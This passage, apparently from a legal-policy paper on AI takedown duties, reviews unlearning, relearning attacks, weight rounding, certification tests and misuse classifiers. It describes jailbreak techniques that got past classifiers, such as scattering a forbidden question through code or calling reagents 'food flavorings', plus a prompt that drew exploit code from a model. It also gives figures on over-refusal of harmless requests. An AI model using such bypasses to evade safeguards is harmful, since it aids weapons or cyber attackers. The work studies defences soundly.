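In one run, RMU was applied to all 36 layers of the model Qwen3-8B, and the model's ability to write Perl was tested often. Before RMU, it solved 94 percent of the problems. The skill declined slowly at first, but between steps 367 and 373 of the training, the share solved fell from 45.5 percent to 11.4 percent. With 33 problems and four attempts at each, that is a drop from 60 correct programs to 15 in six small adjustments of the weights. This was a single run, but with a method called RepNoise, the skill dropped even faster in all eight runs.

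The collapse is so sudden that it is hard to stop at the right moment. Proud and Fram allowed the share of problems the model solved to fall by no more than 0.10 in Python or in Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer. RepNoise eventually lowered the Bash share by 0.20 to 0.25. When they ran RMU on all layers with an automatic stopping rule, three of five runs damaged the model's Bash ability too much before removing enough of its Perl ability. They then tried the natural remedy of adding Bash to the retain set, but all five new runs still did too much damage to Bash before removing enough Perl.

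Changing only one layer worked better than the broader changes, which did too much damage. In all five runs, Proud and Fram could find a point at which the model had lost at least half its Perl and its other skills were within the limits. But eight examples of Perl were enough to bring back at least half of what the model had lost.

They also found that a gentle repair can be partly lost when the developer saves the model. Training uses precise numbers, but developers usually release weights in a coarser format, and rounding erases very small changes. In some early runs, the effect on Perl, measured by the probability the model assigned to correct programs, was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than during training. A developer that tested the model only before saving it could honestly report a repair that the released copy lacks.

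### Looking for the responsible weights

If a developer could find the weights that store a skill, it could in principle change only those weights. Proud and Fram tested four ways of doing this, and none clearly beat edits made without trying to locate the skill.

One technique splits a model's weights into components and selects those that seem to hold a given fact. In a model with only 67 million weights, weak edits to the selected components left the fact in place, and stronger edits harmed neighboring facts. The technique also sometimes selected the same components for different facts. In a larger model, a related technique cut accuracy on facts about film directors from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before it began to damage other film facts. Plain RMU cut accuracy by about 0.70, but Proud and Fram did not check how much damage it did at that point.

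The other two results are inconclusive. The PISCES method edits internal features linked to a concept such as Harry Potter. The edited models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge better than RMU models did, but so did several models in which Proud and Fram had edited features at random. Proud and Fram also wiped the stored entries for particular names, and recall of the related facts fell to 0.06. This works only if the model treats the whole name as one token, and the Qwen3 models did so for one name out of 307.

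These experiments used small models and innocuous skills, and knowledge might be more or less neatly separated in a larger model. Still, a developer facing a deadline in late 2026 could not rely on any of these methods. Proud and Fram suspect that ordinary training scatters related concepts across shared weights. They plan to try steering everything a model learns about a dangerous field into a separate set of weights that the developer can delete later. If this works, takedown becomes much more practical, but only for developers that prepare before anyone complains. A legislature could make such preparation a condition of the safe harbor.

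### Removal, suppression and five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues define removal as taking the influence of data or knowledge out of the weights, and suppression as making certain outputs less likely. Only retraining and closely related methods reliably achieve removal. Bogen and colleagues count most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression, including those that change the weights.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three outcomes of unlearning. A model may only stop giving the answer, it may represent the knowledge more weakly inside, or it may truly forget, which they define as matching a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. They argue that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, and they find that no family of methods they reviewed achieves it. However, their standard suits personal data better than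 capabilities, because a model retrained without that data could still work out how to make a poison.

Bogen and colleagues explain why with a list of five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do.

1. Suppressing an output does not replace removing the data, because the information may remain in the weights.
2. Removing data does not ensure that the output disappears, because models generalize from what is left.
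3. A model is not the same as its outputs. A user can put the forgotten information into the prompt, and the model can then reason with it as if it had never forgotten.
4. An output is not the same as the use someone makes of it, which depends partly on what that person already knows.
5. Both removal and suppression affect things that nobody meant to change.

Some of these mismatches are stronger objections to a takedown rule for capabilities than others. The first is serious for open-weight models, since anyone can work on the weights directly, but it matters less for a hosted model if users can't get at what remains. The fourth applies to a library as much as to a model, and some of these cases would be excluded if the sender of a notice had to show that the model gives more help than a textbook. The fifth has the most experimental support, on subjects from virology to Bash.

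The second weakens the case for takedown the most. In the school-chemistry example, deleting only the papers that give the formulas of toxic molecules would remove too little, while deleting the curriculum would remove too much. No choice in between is obviously right, and Bogen and colleagues doubt that a better algorithm would identify one.

The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attacker who has the formula must still obtain the materials, make and purify the substance, and transport it without attracting attention. Some of the knowledge needed for those steps, such as how to get around controls on purchases, has few honest uses, and a developer could try to remove it without removing school chemistry. Proud and Fram have a similar idea that they have not yet tested, which is to break the links between the steps of a dangerous task and leave the individual facts in place.

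### Would a standard of reasonable efforts rescue the duty?

Bogen and colleagues conclude that policymakers should judge developers by their reasonable best efforts rather than expect perfect results. They did not expect the technology to improve much soon. Scores on WMDP have improved since, but the argument doesn't depend on those scores, because four of the five mismatches would remain even if unlearning had no side effects.

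The proposal does make it possible to comply with a takedown duty. If the law required a capability to be removed permanently, almost no developer could comply by changing the weights, so the safe harbor would give developers little reason to act. Copyright law is similar, since a host that removes a film keeps its protection even if another user uploads the same film an hour later.

But a failed repair can harm people other than the developer. Suppose a developer does its best to remove a model's ability to guide an attack on a water plant, the repair fails, and criminals attack a plant two months later. The plant could sue under a rule that protects developers only if their repairs work, but not under a rule that protects reasonable efforts, even though the developer knew about the danger and the plant did not. That may be acceptable when the failure reveals a paragraph from a novel, but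 it is much harder to accept when people can die.

A standard of reasonable efforts would also give developers little of the certainty that makes a safe harbor attractive. A court would have to hear evidence about which method the developer chose, what it tested and what others in the industry were doing. That is close to an ordinary negligence trial, in which a careful developer already has a defense and the injured person already faces much the same argument.

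The word "efforts" is also easy to satisfy. A developer that ran one of the three methods that barely altered Llama-3.1-8B could truthfully say that it had used a published unlearning technique before the deadline. To exclude this, the law would have to require results. Based on Proud and Fram's requirements, it could cap how well the model may still perform the dangerous task, under attacks of a stated strength and with questions in several formats, and limit the loss of neighboring skills. It could set the cap above zero, so that developers need not achieve perfection, and publish both limits in advance, so that they know the standard. None of the methods that Proud and Fram tried would have passed, at least for weights that an attacker can download. A legislature that wanted developers to qualify by changing the weights alone would have to test against weaker attacks or accept more damage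 to legitimate work.

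## Testing whether a removed capability is gone

A developer that wants legal protection for a fix has to show that the fix worked. A model can stop answering the prompts in the notice and still have the knowledge, so testing those prompts is not enough. Proud and Fram, who tried to remove Perl from Qwen3-8B, described a stricter test that a law could adopt with few changes.

### The acceptance test

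The repaired model must keep its other abilities:

$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\theta_0) \le \epsilon$$

It must also stay bad at the dangerous task, whatever anyone with a stated budget does to it:

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B),\ f \in \mathcal{F}} M_f\bigl(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\bigr) \le \tau$$

$\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the weights before and after the repair. $\Delta U_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss in the abilities the model should keep, and $\epsilon$ is the largest loss allowed. $a$ is one attempt to restore the capability, and $\mathcal{A}(B)$ is the set of all attempts within the budget $B$. A format $f$ is a way of asking the question, such as an open question or a list of options, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of formats the tester must cover. $M_f$ is the model's score on the dangerous task in that format, and $\tau$ is the highest score that still passes. "Cast" means rounding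 the weights to the precision at which people will run the model.

Because the formula takes the maximum, the model fails if a single attempt succeeds in a single format. Suppose the threshold is 20 percent and a tester makes three attempts in each of two formats. Five of the six scores are 10 percent and the other is 40 percent. The average is 15 percent, but the model fails, as it should, because a criminal needs only one method that works.

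### What a regulator would have to decide first

A regulator would have to choose all these values before testing starts. Otherwise a developer could look at its results and argue for a threshold just above them.

The right threshold depends on the test format. A cap of 10 percent might make sense for a test that requires working programs, but not for a four-option exam, where a model that knows nothing scores about 25 percent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. The framework is a joint project of the safety organization Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It calls for a wider margin of safety than for hosted models, because a developer cannot restrict access to weights that people have already downloaded.

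The limit on collateral damage needs to specify which skills it covers as well as how large a drop is allowed. Proud and Fram allowed a drop of 0.10 in neighboring programming languages but only 0.03 in facts about other film directors. They aimed to remove half of the model's Perl ability but, to allow for measurement error, counted a run as successful only if the measured loss was at least 56 percent. Such a margin is sensible when the test has only 33 problems.

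The budget is the hardest value to choose. A regulator could state it as a number of training examples or training steps, an amount of computing, or a sum of money that includes the cost of skilled labor. The right size depends on whom the law is meant to stop, since a government laboratory has a far larger budget than an amateur with a rented computer.

The developer should not run the test alone. Casper and colleagues report that developers of protective methods have claimed resistance to thousands of training examples, but outside testers found that the methods held for only several hundred steps. Researchers who design a defense naturally test it against the attacks they had in mind. Proud and Fram trained three models to keep refusing questions under one kind of tampering, and the models still refused at least 89 percent of the time under that kind. After eight steps of retraining, a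 different kind of tampering, they refused 20 percent of the time or less. A regulator could therefore publish the thresholds and the budget but keep the questions and the exact recovery attempts secret.

### Knowledge that survives a change of question

Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" Both copies refused all 159 questions held back for the test. Proud and Fram then had a much smaller model suggest answers and asked the two copies about each one. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the copies picked it 90.8 percent of the time, close to the 96.2 percent for the untouched model.

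These answers depended heavily on the smaller model. Over all 159 questions, including those whose list lacked the right answer, the copies chose correctly 83.7 percent of the time. The smaller model's own majority answer was right 85.2 percent of the time, so someone who already had that model would have gained nothing by consulting the copies. The experiment shows that the knowledge was still in the weights, but not that it would have helped anyone. Proud and Fram had also looked at some of the questions while planning the study.

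These copies had only learned to refuse, so it is not very surprising that they retained the answers. Proud and Fram found a similar gap with RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activations. After the deepest edits, the models' accuracy at ranking possible completions of a sentence fell to between 47 and 60 percent, but they identified every true answer when asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate. All the RMU edits in this experiment also exceeded the limits on collateral damage.

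The same thing happened with film directors. After tampering removed their refusals, five protected models named the right director in at most 46 percent of cases but ranked him first among four candidates at least 94 percent of the time. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Proud and Fram used different questions for the two measurements and chose the tampering partly because it kept recognition high.

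A model's ability to recognize a correct answer matters most when the dangerous information is short. Someone who needs the name of a chemical can list the possibilities and ask the model about each one. A forty-step laboratory procedure has too many possible versions to list, although a patient person could ask about one step at a time. WMDP, the usual test of dangerous knowledge, is a multiple-choice exam, so it measures recognition but not whether the model can write the procedure. An acceptance test needs both multiple-choice questions and questions that ask the model to write the answer.

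### How rounding can undo a repair

Developers often use 32 bits per weight during training, then release and run the model at 16 bits or fewer to save memory. A very small edit can vanish when the developer saves the model in the coarser format, because the edited weight can round to the same value as the original.

In the common 16-bit format bf16, a weight stored as roughly 0.0123 has neighboring values about 0.00006 away. If the repair changes the weight by 0.00001, rounding restores the old value, but a change of 0.0001 survives. More generally, bf16 erases any change smaller than about 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the weight.

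Rounding weights to a lower precision can erase larger edits. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, and Proud and Fram cite earlier work in which rounding to 4 bits brought back information that a model had unlearned. People commonly run open-weight models at 4 bits to fit them on a home computer, so a user could undo a repair without knowing that the model had been repaired.

Rounding can also make a weak repair look strong. In the gentlest of Proud and Fram's recovery attempts, rounding the weights to 16 bits erased about 82 percent of the regained Perl ability, though the estimate has a wide margin of error. A tester who tried only that attempt would have concluded that the repair worked. After stronger attempts, the model kept almost all the ability it had regained, so developers can't rely on rounding as a defense.

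A tester has to run the model at each precision that people are likely to use, because counting the weights that changed is not enough. In eight other retrained models, rounding wiped out 37 to 41 percent of the intended weight changes but hardly affected the models' responses to harmful requests.

### Relearning

Relearning is the return of an unlearned capability after a little further training. All five of Proud and Fram's successful single-layer edits failed this way after training on only eight examples. Shankar and colleagues describe a model treated with the unlearning method RMU that regained most of its hazardous capabilities after training on as few as ten unrelated examples. They also report that tampering without changing the weights returned the model's WMDP biology score to 64.7 percent, against 64.4 percent before unlearning. Xiao and colleagues note that training on harmless,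 unrelated tasks can reverse unlearning, so relearning can also happen by accident.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. It tested ten earlier defenses on the WMDP biology benchmark by retraining each model with several settings, and none of the ten withstood all of them. Under the most aggressive setting, the nine defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took about 20 to 66 training steps to score above 60 percent on the benchmark, compared with 10 steps for an untouched Llama. A separate model, whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of its training data, took about 126 steps.

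The acceptance test has to cover many attempts. When a model protected by a defense called TAR was trained with the gentlest setting, its score rose only from 29.0 to 30.7 percent after 510 steps, so a testing body that tried nothing else would have approved it. With a stronger setting, the score passed 60 percent in about 126 steps.

Some of the improvement in these tests was new learning, since the untouched Llama also improved, from 48.2 percent to above 60. This matters legally because a developer could fairly object that the attacker had put the capability into the model. Xiao and colleagues largely avoided this problem by making a model unlearn a body of material, retraining it on four-fifths of that material, and asking questions about the remaining fifth, which overlapped as little as possible with the rest. Improvement on those questions comes mostly from knowledge the model had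 kept.

### Repairs that last longer

Several methods from 2026 do much better than RMU. The strongest evidence is for Xiao and colleagues' combination, which steers the repair away from the few directions along which a model's activations vary most. They derived an approximate formula for how much of a repair retraining undoes along direction $k$:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

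In this formula, $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along the direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If the variance is 100 times larger along one direction than along another, retraining that undoes 90 percent of the repair along the first undoes only about 2 percent along the second. The derivation simplifies by assuming that the network responds linearly to small changes, but measurements on Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

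Li, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for fragile repairs in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*. They argue that unlearning often leaves the knowledge in place and trains previously idle weights to suppress it, and that further training easily disrupts this suppression. Their method, FDCU, discourages changes to any weight that was not already helping to produce the unwanted answer. It also limits how much the weights that matter for general knowledge can change.

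The table gives WMDP scores in percent.

| Test and method | Model | Subject | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, RMU | Llama-3.1-8B | Computer security | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| Xiao and colleagues, their combination | Llama-3.1-8B | Computer security | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Xiao and colleagues, RMU | Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
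| Xiao and colleagues, their combination | Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Li and colleagues, FDCU | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Biology | Not given | 31.9 | 32.5 |
| Li and colleagues, ELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Biology | Not given | 32.2 | 41.2 |
| Rosati and colleagues, ELM | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Biology | 48.2 | 20.4 | 67.1 |

Xiao and colleagues' result is an advance. It held up on two other models, with 8 and 9 billion weights, and against an attacker who had a copy of the original model and tried to make the repaired one imitate its internal activations. But they had only 203 questions on computer security and 144 on biology. The held-out fifth contained about 41 security questions and 29 biology questions, so differences of a few points mean little. In their full results, an older technique added to the same base method did slightly better on computer security, at 28.5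 percent after relearning, and worse on biology. They did not test whether rounding the weights or using cleverly worded prompts would bring the knowledge back.

The evidence for FDCU is thinner. It comes from one light round of retraining on 20 percent of the forget set, and an earlier method called CIR did almost as well in the same test. In the two ELM rows, the score rose by 9 points under the light retraining and by 47 points under Rosati and colleagues' most aggressive setting, which suggests that the choice of retraining matters a lot. The models and procedures differ somewhat, so this is not a controlled comparison, but I expect FDCU would look less impressive under the harsher test. Nobody has shown this, because Rosati and colleagues did not include FDCU or Xiao and colleagues' combination among the ten defenses they tried.

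### Can mathematics guarantee resistance?

A proof that the capability is gone would be better than a list of failed attempts to recover it, since a proof would also cover attempts nobody had thought of. Two papers from 2026 show why such a proof is hard to get.

Rosati and colleagues built a defense called SpecDef, which rewrites some of the weights so that the model gives the same answers but becomes unstable when anyone trains it further. When the defense was strong enough, all the ordinary retraining they tried ruined the model before restoring the knowledge. They also proved that an attacker who understands the defense can get around it by making the model larger. The proof covers a broad class of defenses that work by slowing training down.

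The defender gains little by making SpecDef stronger. In a test on a model with 360 million weights, a defense 100 times stronger raised the enlargement an attacker needs only from about four times to about ten times. Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety from security. SpecDef could stop honest users from removing a safeguard by accident and deter attackers with little skill or money, but it would not stop a government that wanted a weapon.

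In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) examine whether removing all the relevant information would be enough to certify tamper resistance. They define a certificate as a minimum number of training steps that recovery must take, calculated from something measurable in the released model. They measure information by how much the model's internal state reveals about the right answers. If it reveals nothing, one might expect recovery to be slow.

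Their counterexample needs only one weight, $a$. The input $x$ is either 1 or −1, the right answer is $x$ itself, and the model's output is $ax$. Suppose the developer releases the model with $a = 0$. The output is then always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. Retraining tries to minimize the error

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

whose slope at $a = 0$ is −1. A single step of size 1 against the slope moves $a$ to 1, and the model is now always right. A certificate based on information alone can therefore never promise more than one step, even when the information is zero.

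Information describes what the model does now, while the speed of relearning depends on how its output would change if the weights changed. For example, a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, might output $abx$ for an input $x$. If $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the output is always 0, but one training step restores the skill completely. If both weights are 0, the output is also always 0, and the slope is zero in every direction, so the same training never changes the weights. The two models contain equally little information, but the first is far easier to restore.

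These are toy models whose input already contains the answer. They rule out a universal guarantee, but they do not show that every unlearned model recovers quickly. The experiments suggest that the problem also affects real networks. Rosati and colleagues made a small language model, BERT-Tiny, unlearn a task, and in one run it took 280 steps to relearn the task. After they rewrote the weights in an equivalent form that left every output unchanged, relearning took 25 steps.

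They also compared two versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, one trained without the filtered-out biology material. Filtering had seemed to slow relearning. After 293 steps, the filtered version scored 58.5 percent on the retraining questions and the unfiltered one 68.9 percent. But when they rewrote the filtered version in an equivalent form, it reached 69.3 percent. They conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to make a model resist relearning. That seems too strong, because the rewritten filtered version still scored lower on questions kept out of the retraining, at 54.0 percent compared with 60.0 percent for the unfiltered one. With three runs of each, the gap could be chance or a real benefit of filtering.

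Slow relearning is not evidence that a capability is absent, either. On average, the BERT models that had unlearned the task took 252 steps to relearn it, while models that had never learned it took 75. The comparison is imperfect because the never-taught models were also worse at their other task. But a tester who treated slow relearning as evidence of absence would have wrongly judged the capability more likely to be absent from the models that had once learned it than from those that never had.

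### How far the experiments can be trusted

Most of these models have between 67 million and 9 billion weights, and the largest has 20 billion. Leading models are much bigger and might need fewer examples to relearn a skill. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have not yet shown that some of the newer approaches work at that scale.

Proud and Fram also used stand-in tasks, Perl and geography, because nobody should train a model on real weapons work to test whether it can forget it. Eight reliable examples of a step in making a nerve agent are hard to obtain, unlike eight Perl programs, and someone who had them would need the model less. So relearning may be harder for dangerous capabilities than these results suggest. This is only partly reassuring, because training on related or even harmless material has restored some unlearned knowledge.

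Because testers have limited budgets, evidence that a repair failed is more trustworthy than evidence that it worked. Restoring a capability shows that the repair fails at that budget. If a tester can't restore it, the repair may be good, or the tester may have missed something, as with TAR.

### What a testing body could certify

A testing body could certify today that a repair withstood specified attempts to undo it, up to a stated cost. In the water plant case, to use invented figures, an accredited laboratory might certify that it spent six weeks and $200,000 trying to restore the model's ability to plan such an attack. It used up to 1,000 training examples, several kinds of retraining and four question formats, at 32, 16 and 4 bits per weight. The model never completed more than 5 percent of the test tasks, and it lost no more than 3 points on any of twelve related engineering exams.

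A certificate like this would need an expiry date, because computing gets cheaper and researchers find better ways to restore capabilities. It should also lapse if someone shows that recovery costs less than the certified amount. A court could still use the certificate to compare the stated cost with what the people most likely to misuse the model could afford.

No testing body could certify that the capability is absent, because that would mean ruling out every format and every recovery attempt, including ones nobody has invented. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make harmful retraining sufficiently burdensome.

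Testing a hosted model can take much less effort. If users can't download the weights or retrain the model, the tester needs to try only what users can do through the app or API. A repair could pass that test even if training on eight examples would undo it, as long as it withstood rephrased questions, lists of candidate answers and attempts to trick the model.

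## Patching a model that the developer hosts

Takedown is most likely to work for hosted models, because the developer never releases the weights. When the developer changes the model or adds a filter, the change applies to every user's next request, even if the user doesn't want it. The weights usually exist in more than one physical copy. Anthropic, for example, offers its models on its own platform and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But nobody outside these companies has a copy that could keep running unpatched.

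A developer that hosts its model can often respond to a notice by changing who may use the model or by filtering its inputs or outputs, without making the model unlearn anything.

### From closing an account to withdrawing the model

The quickest patch is to suspend an account, which takes minutes once the developer decides to. This stops one person, who may open another account, and leaves the capability available to everyone else. It also tends to come late, since the developer usually has to notice the misuse first. Most legitimate users lose nothing, but a mistaken suspension can be serious for the person affected, as it was for safety researchers whose accounts companies closed without warning.

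Withdrawing the whole model can be almost as quick, but it stops every legitimate use along with every harmful one, so developers have good reason to avoid it. Going back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, disrupts legitimate users less, but it helps only if the earlier version lacks the dangerous capability.

A developer can also switch off one feature, such as web search or running code, or limit the model to vetted users. People who relied on the feature then lose it, and people who cannot get approval lose access to the model. Switching off a feature should be fast, but limiting access to certain users is fast only if the developer can already distinguish them from other users.

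Filters and refusal training are slower but disrupt less legitimate work. Building and testing a filter may take days or weeks. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, is probably the slowest of these patches because it changes the weights, so the developer should test the whole model again before releasing it. It also typically makes the model decline harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones.

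These patches work well in combination. A developer that receives an alarming notice can withdraw a feature the same day and restore it once a filter is ready. A law could likewise give the developer a day or two to stop the danger by any means, and longer to make a repair that restores the feature for legitimate users.

### How a misuse filter works

Most of these filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a conversation and block it when a request or an answer looks dangerous. The developer writes rules about what is allowed and forbidden, generates artificial conversations that illustrate them, and trains the classifier on those conversations. A classifier is more flexible than the table of false statements that Volokh proposed for libel, because it can recognize wording that nobody has listed.

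*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system of this kind at Anthropic. One classifier examined the user's prompt and another the model's answer. Together they increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that design that Anthropic's researchers later found. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and ask the model to assemble and answer it, so that the first classifier detected only harmless fragments. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", which would fool a classifier that checked the answer without the prompt.

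Their remedy was a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. It cost half as much again to run as the earlier pair, so they looked for a cheaper way to screen ordinary traffic. They settled on a linear probe, which uses the activations that the model computes anyway as it writes. In its simplest form, the probe's estimate at token $t$ that a conversation is harmful is

$$p_t = \sigma\left(W^{\top}\psi_t + b\right)$$

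where $\psi_t$ is a list of the model's activations at that token, $W$ sets how much each activation counts as evidence of harm, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. In training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a block. For a model with 27 billion weights, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

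In the final system, the probe watches everything and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a score before it is converted to a probability. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the weighted sum is 0.75. The system blocks the conversation if this sum exceeds the developer's threshold. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests.

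Filters suit a legal deadline mainly because a developer can build a classifier without retraining the model it protects. The probe is a partial exception because it reads one model's activations, so each new model needs its own probe.

### Measured performance

Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards to people who could break four versions of the filter. The testers looked for one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious flaw if more than five of the eight answers scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's on a list of required details.

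| Version | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

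The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. If the first version in the table cost about as much to run as the 2025 system, the last one adds less than 1 percent to the computing bill, so a developer can hardly argue that such a filter is too expensive.

False refusals are also rare on average. The last version flagged about 1 query in 2,000 during a month of trials on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million queries a day would refuse 50,000 of them, though some of those refusals would be correct. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent with a figure of 0.38 percent from 2025, which makes the new techniques look better than they are. Their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073 percent, and two of the intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The 2025 figure is also a share of conversations rather than queries.

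The average refusal rate doesn't show how refusals differ between users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. A toxicologist could be refused every week, while someone who asks for recipes and travel advice may never be.

The evidence on security is promising but limited. One flaw is too few to rank the last version with confidence. If that version were no safer than the first, testers would have expected to find between three and four flaws in 198,000 attempts, but there would still have been about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The versions also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed over time. Nobody in the reward program found a method that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two versions, but experts outside the program found one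 against the third version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

All these figures come from Anthropic and concern weapons of mass destruction. Filtering is harder in computer security, where a defender and an attacker may type the same request.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

One patch to a cybersecurity filter has a known timeline. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a small number of trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, for defensive security work.

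Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all users.

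According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained an improved classifier to target the behavior described in Amazon's report. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal.

The new filter may have been ready sooner, since the return date also depended on the government. Either way, Anthropic would have met a thirty-day deadline like the one in the water plant example. The public had access to the faulty version for only three days, and nobody could use it while the company worked on the repair. It probably helped that, in the month before launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

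Anthropic said its new filter blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The company says the answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". This is somewhat reassuring, but the public has only the company's account of the researchers' findings.

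Legitimate users lost the model for 19 days, and the patched version blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reports. Fable 5 notifies users when it blocks a request and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. This makes false alarms less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

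The complaint probably didn't deserve such a drastic response. Anthropic found in tests that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the one exploit. By that account, Amazon had shown that a safeguard could fail, but not that Fable 5 gave attackers help they lacked. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. If that conclusion is right, though, a regime that required evidence of extra help would have rejected the notice, or at least allowed the model to stay up during the repair.

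Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Legislators could adapt such a scale to set deadlines, but they would have to decide carefully what belongs in the top category. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but the example it gives is a jailbreak that criminals are already using to cripple power grids or banks. A law meant to prevent deaths should require the same speed before an attack has begun.

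### Holding back the next model

A filter is easiest to repair before anyone depends on the model. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also made a separate decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. That delay was not a response to any particular incident, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

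The pause is a reason to judge published block rates by how much each model could help attackers. A filter that lets through one serious attack in 198,000 attempts may be good enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but inadequate for a model that gives attackers much more help. The developer can compensate by blocking more borderline requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but then more honest users get refusals. Delaying release postpones that choice and takes nothing away from current customers, but the developer loses sales. A safe harbor that covered all harm before the first notice would give less cautious companies little reason to accept that loss.

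### The capability behind the filter

A filter leaves the capability in the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a clear example because they are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model at the time and all but the most skilled human experts. A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5 would get that ability and could leave out the classifiers. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so the thief would copy its effects too, but could undo them with a little further training, as Proud and Fram's experiments suggest.

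This arrangement also lets trusted defenders keep using an ability that the public cannot reach, which would be impossible if the developer had removed it from the only copy of the model.

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. A safe harbor that accepts filters should therefore also require the developer to secure its weights, and it should state what happens after a theft. The developer might keep its immunity for the period when the filter worked but lose it for attacks carried out with the stolen copy, at least if its security had been poor.

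A filter can also weaken without theft, because the developer keeps adjusting it. On August 7, about two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic changed the model's biology filter so that it handed about 85 percent fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) presents this as a large reduction in false alarms, which presumably helped people asking about their lab results. But any change that lets more requests through could also let more of the dangerous ones through. Unlike a deleted film, a filter therefore needs repeated checks. A certificate from a testing body should apply to one version of the filter, and the developer should have to repeat the relevant tests whenever it loosens the rules.

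### Variants of the reported prompt

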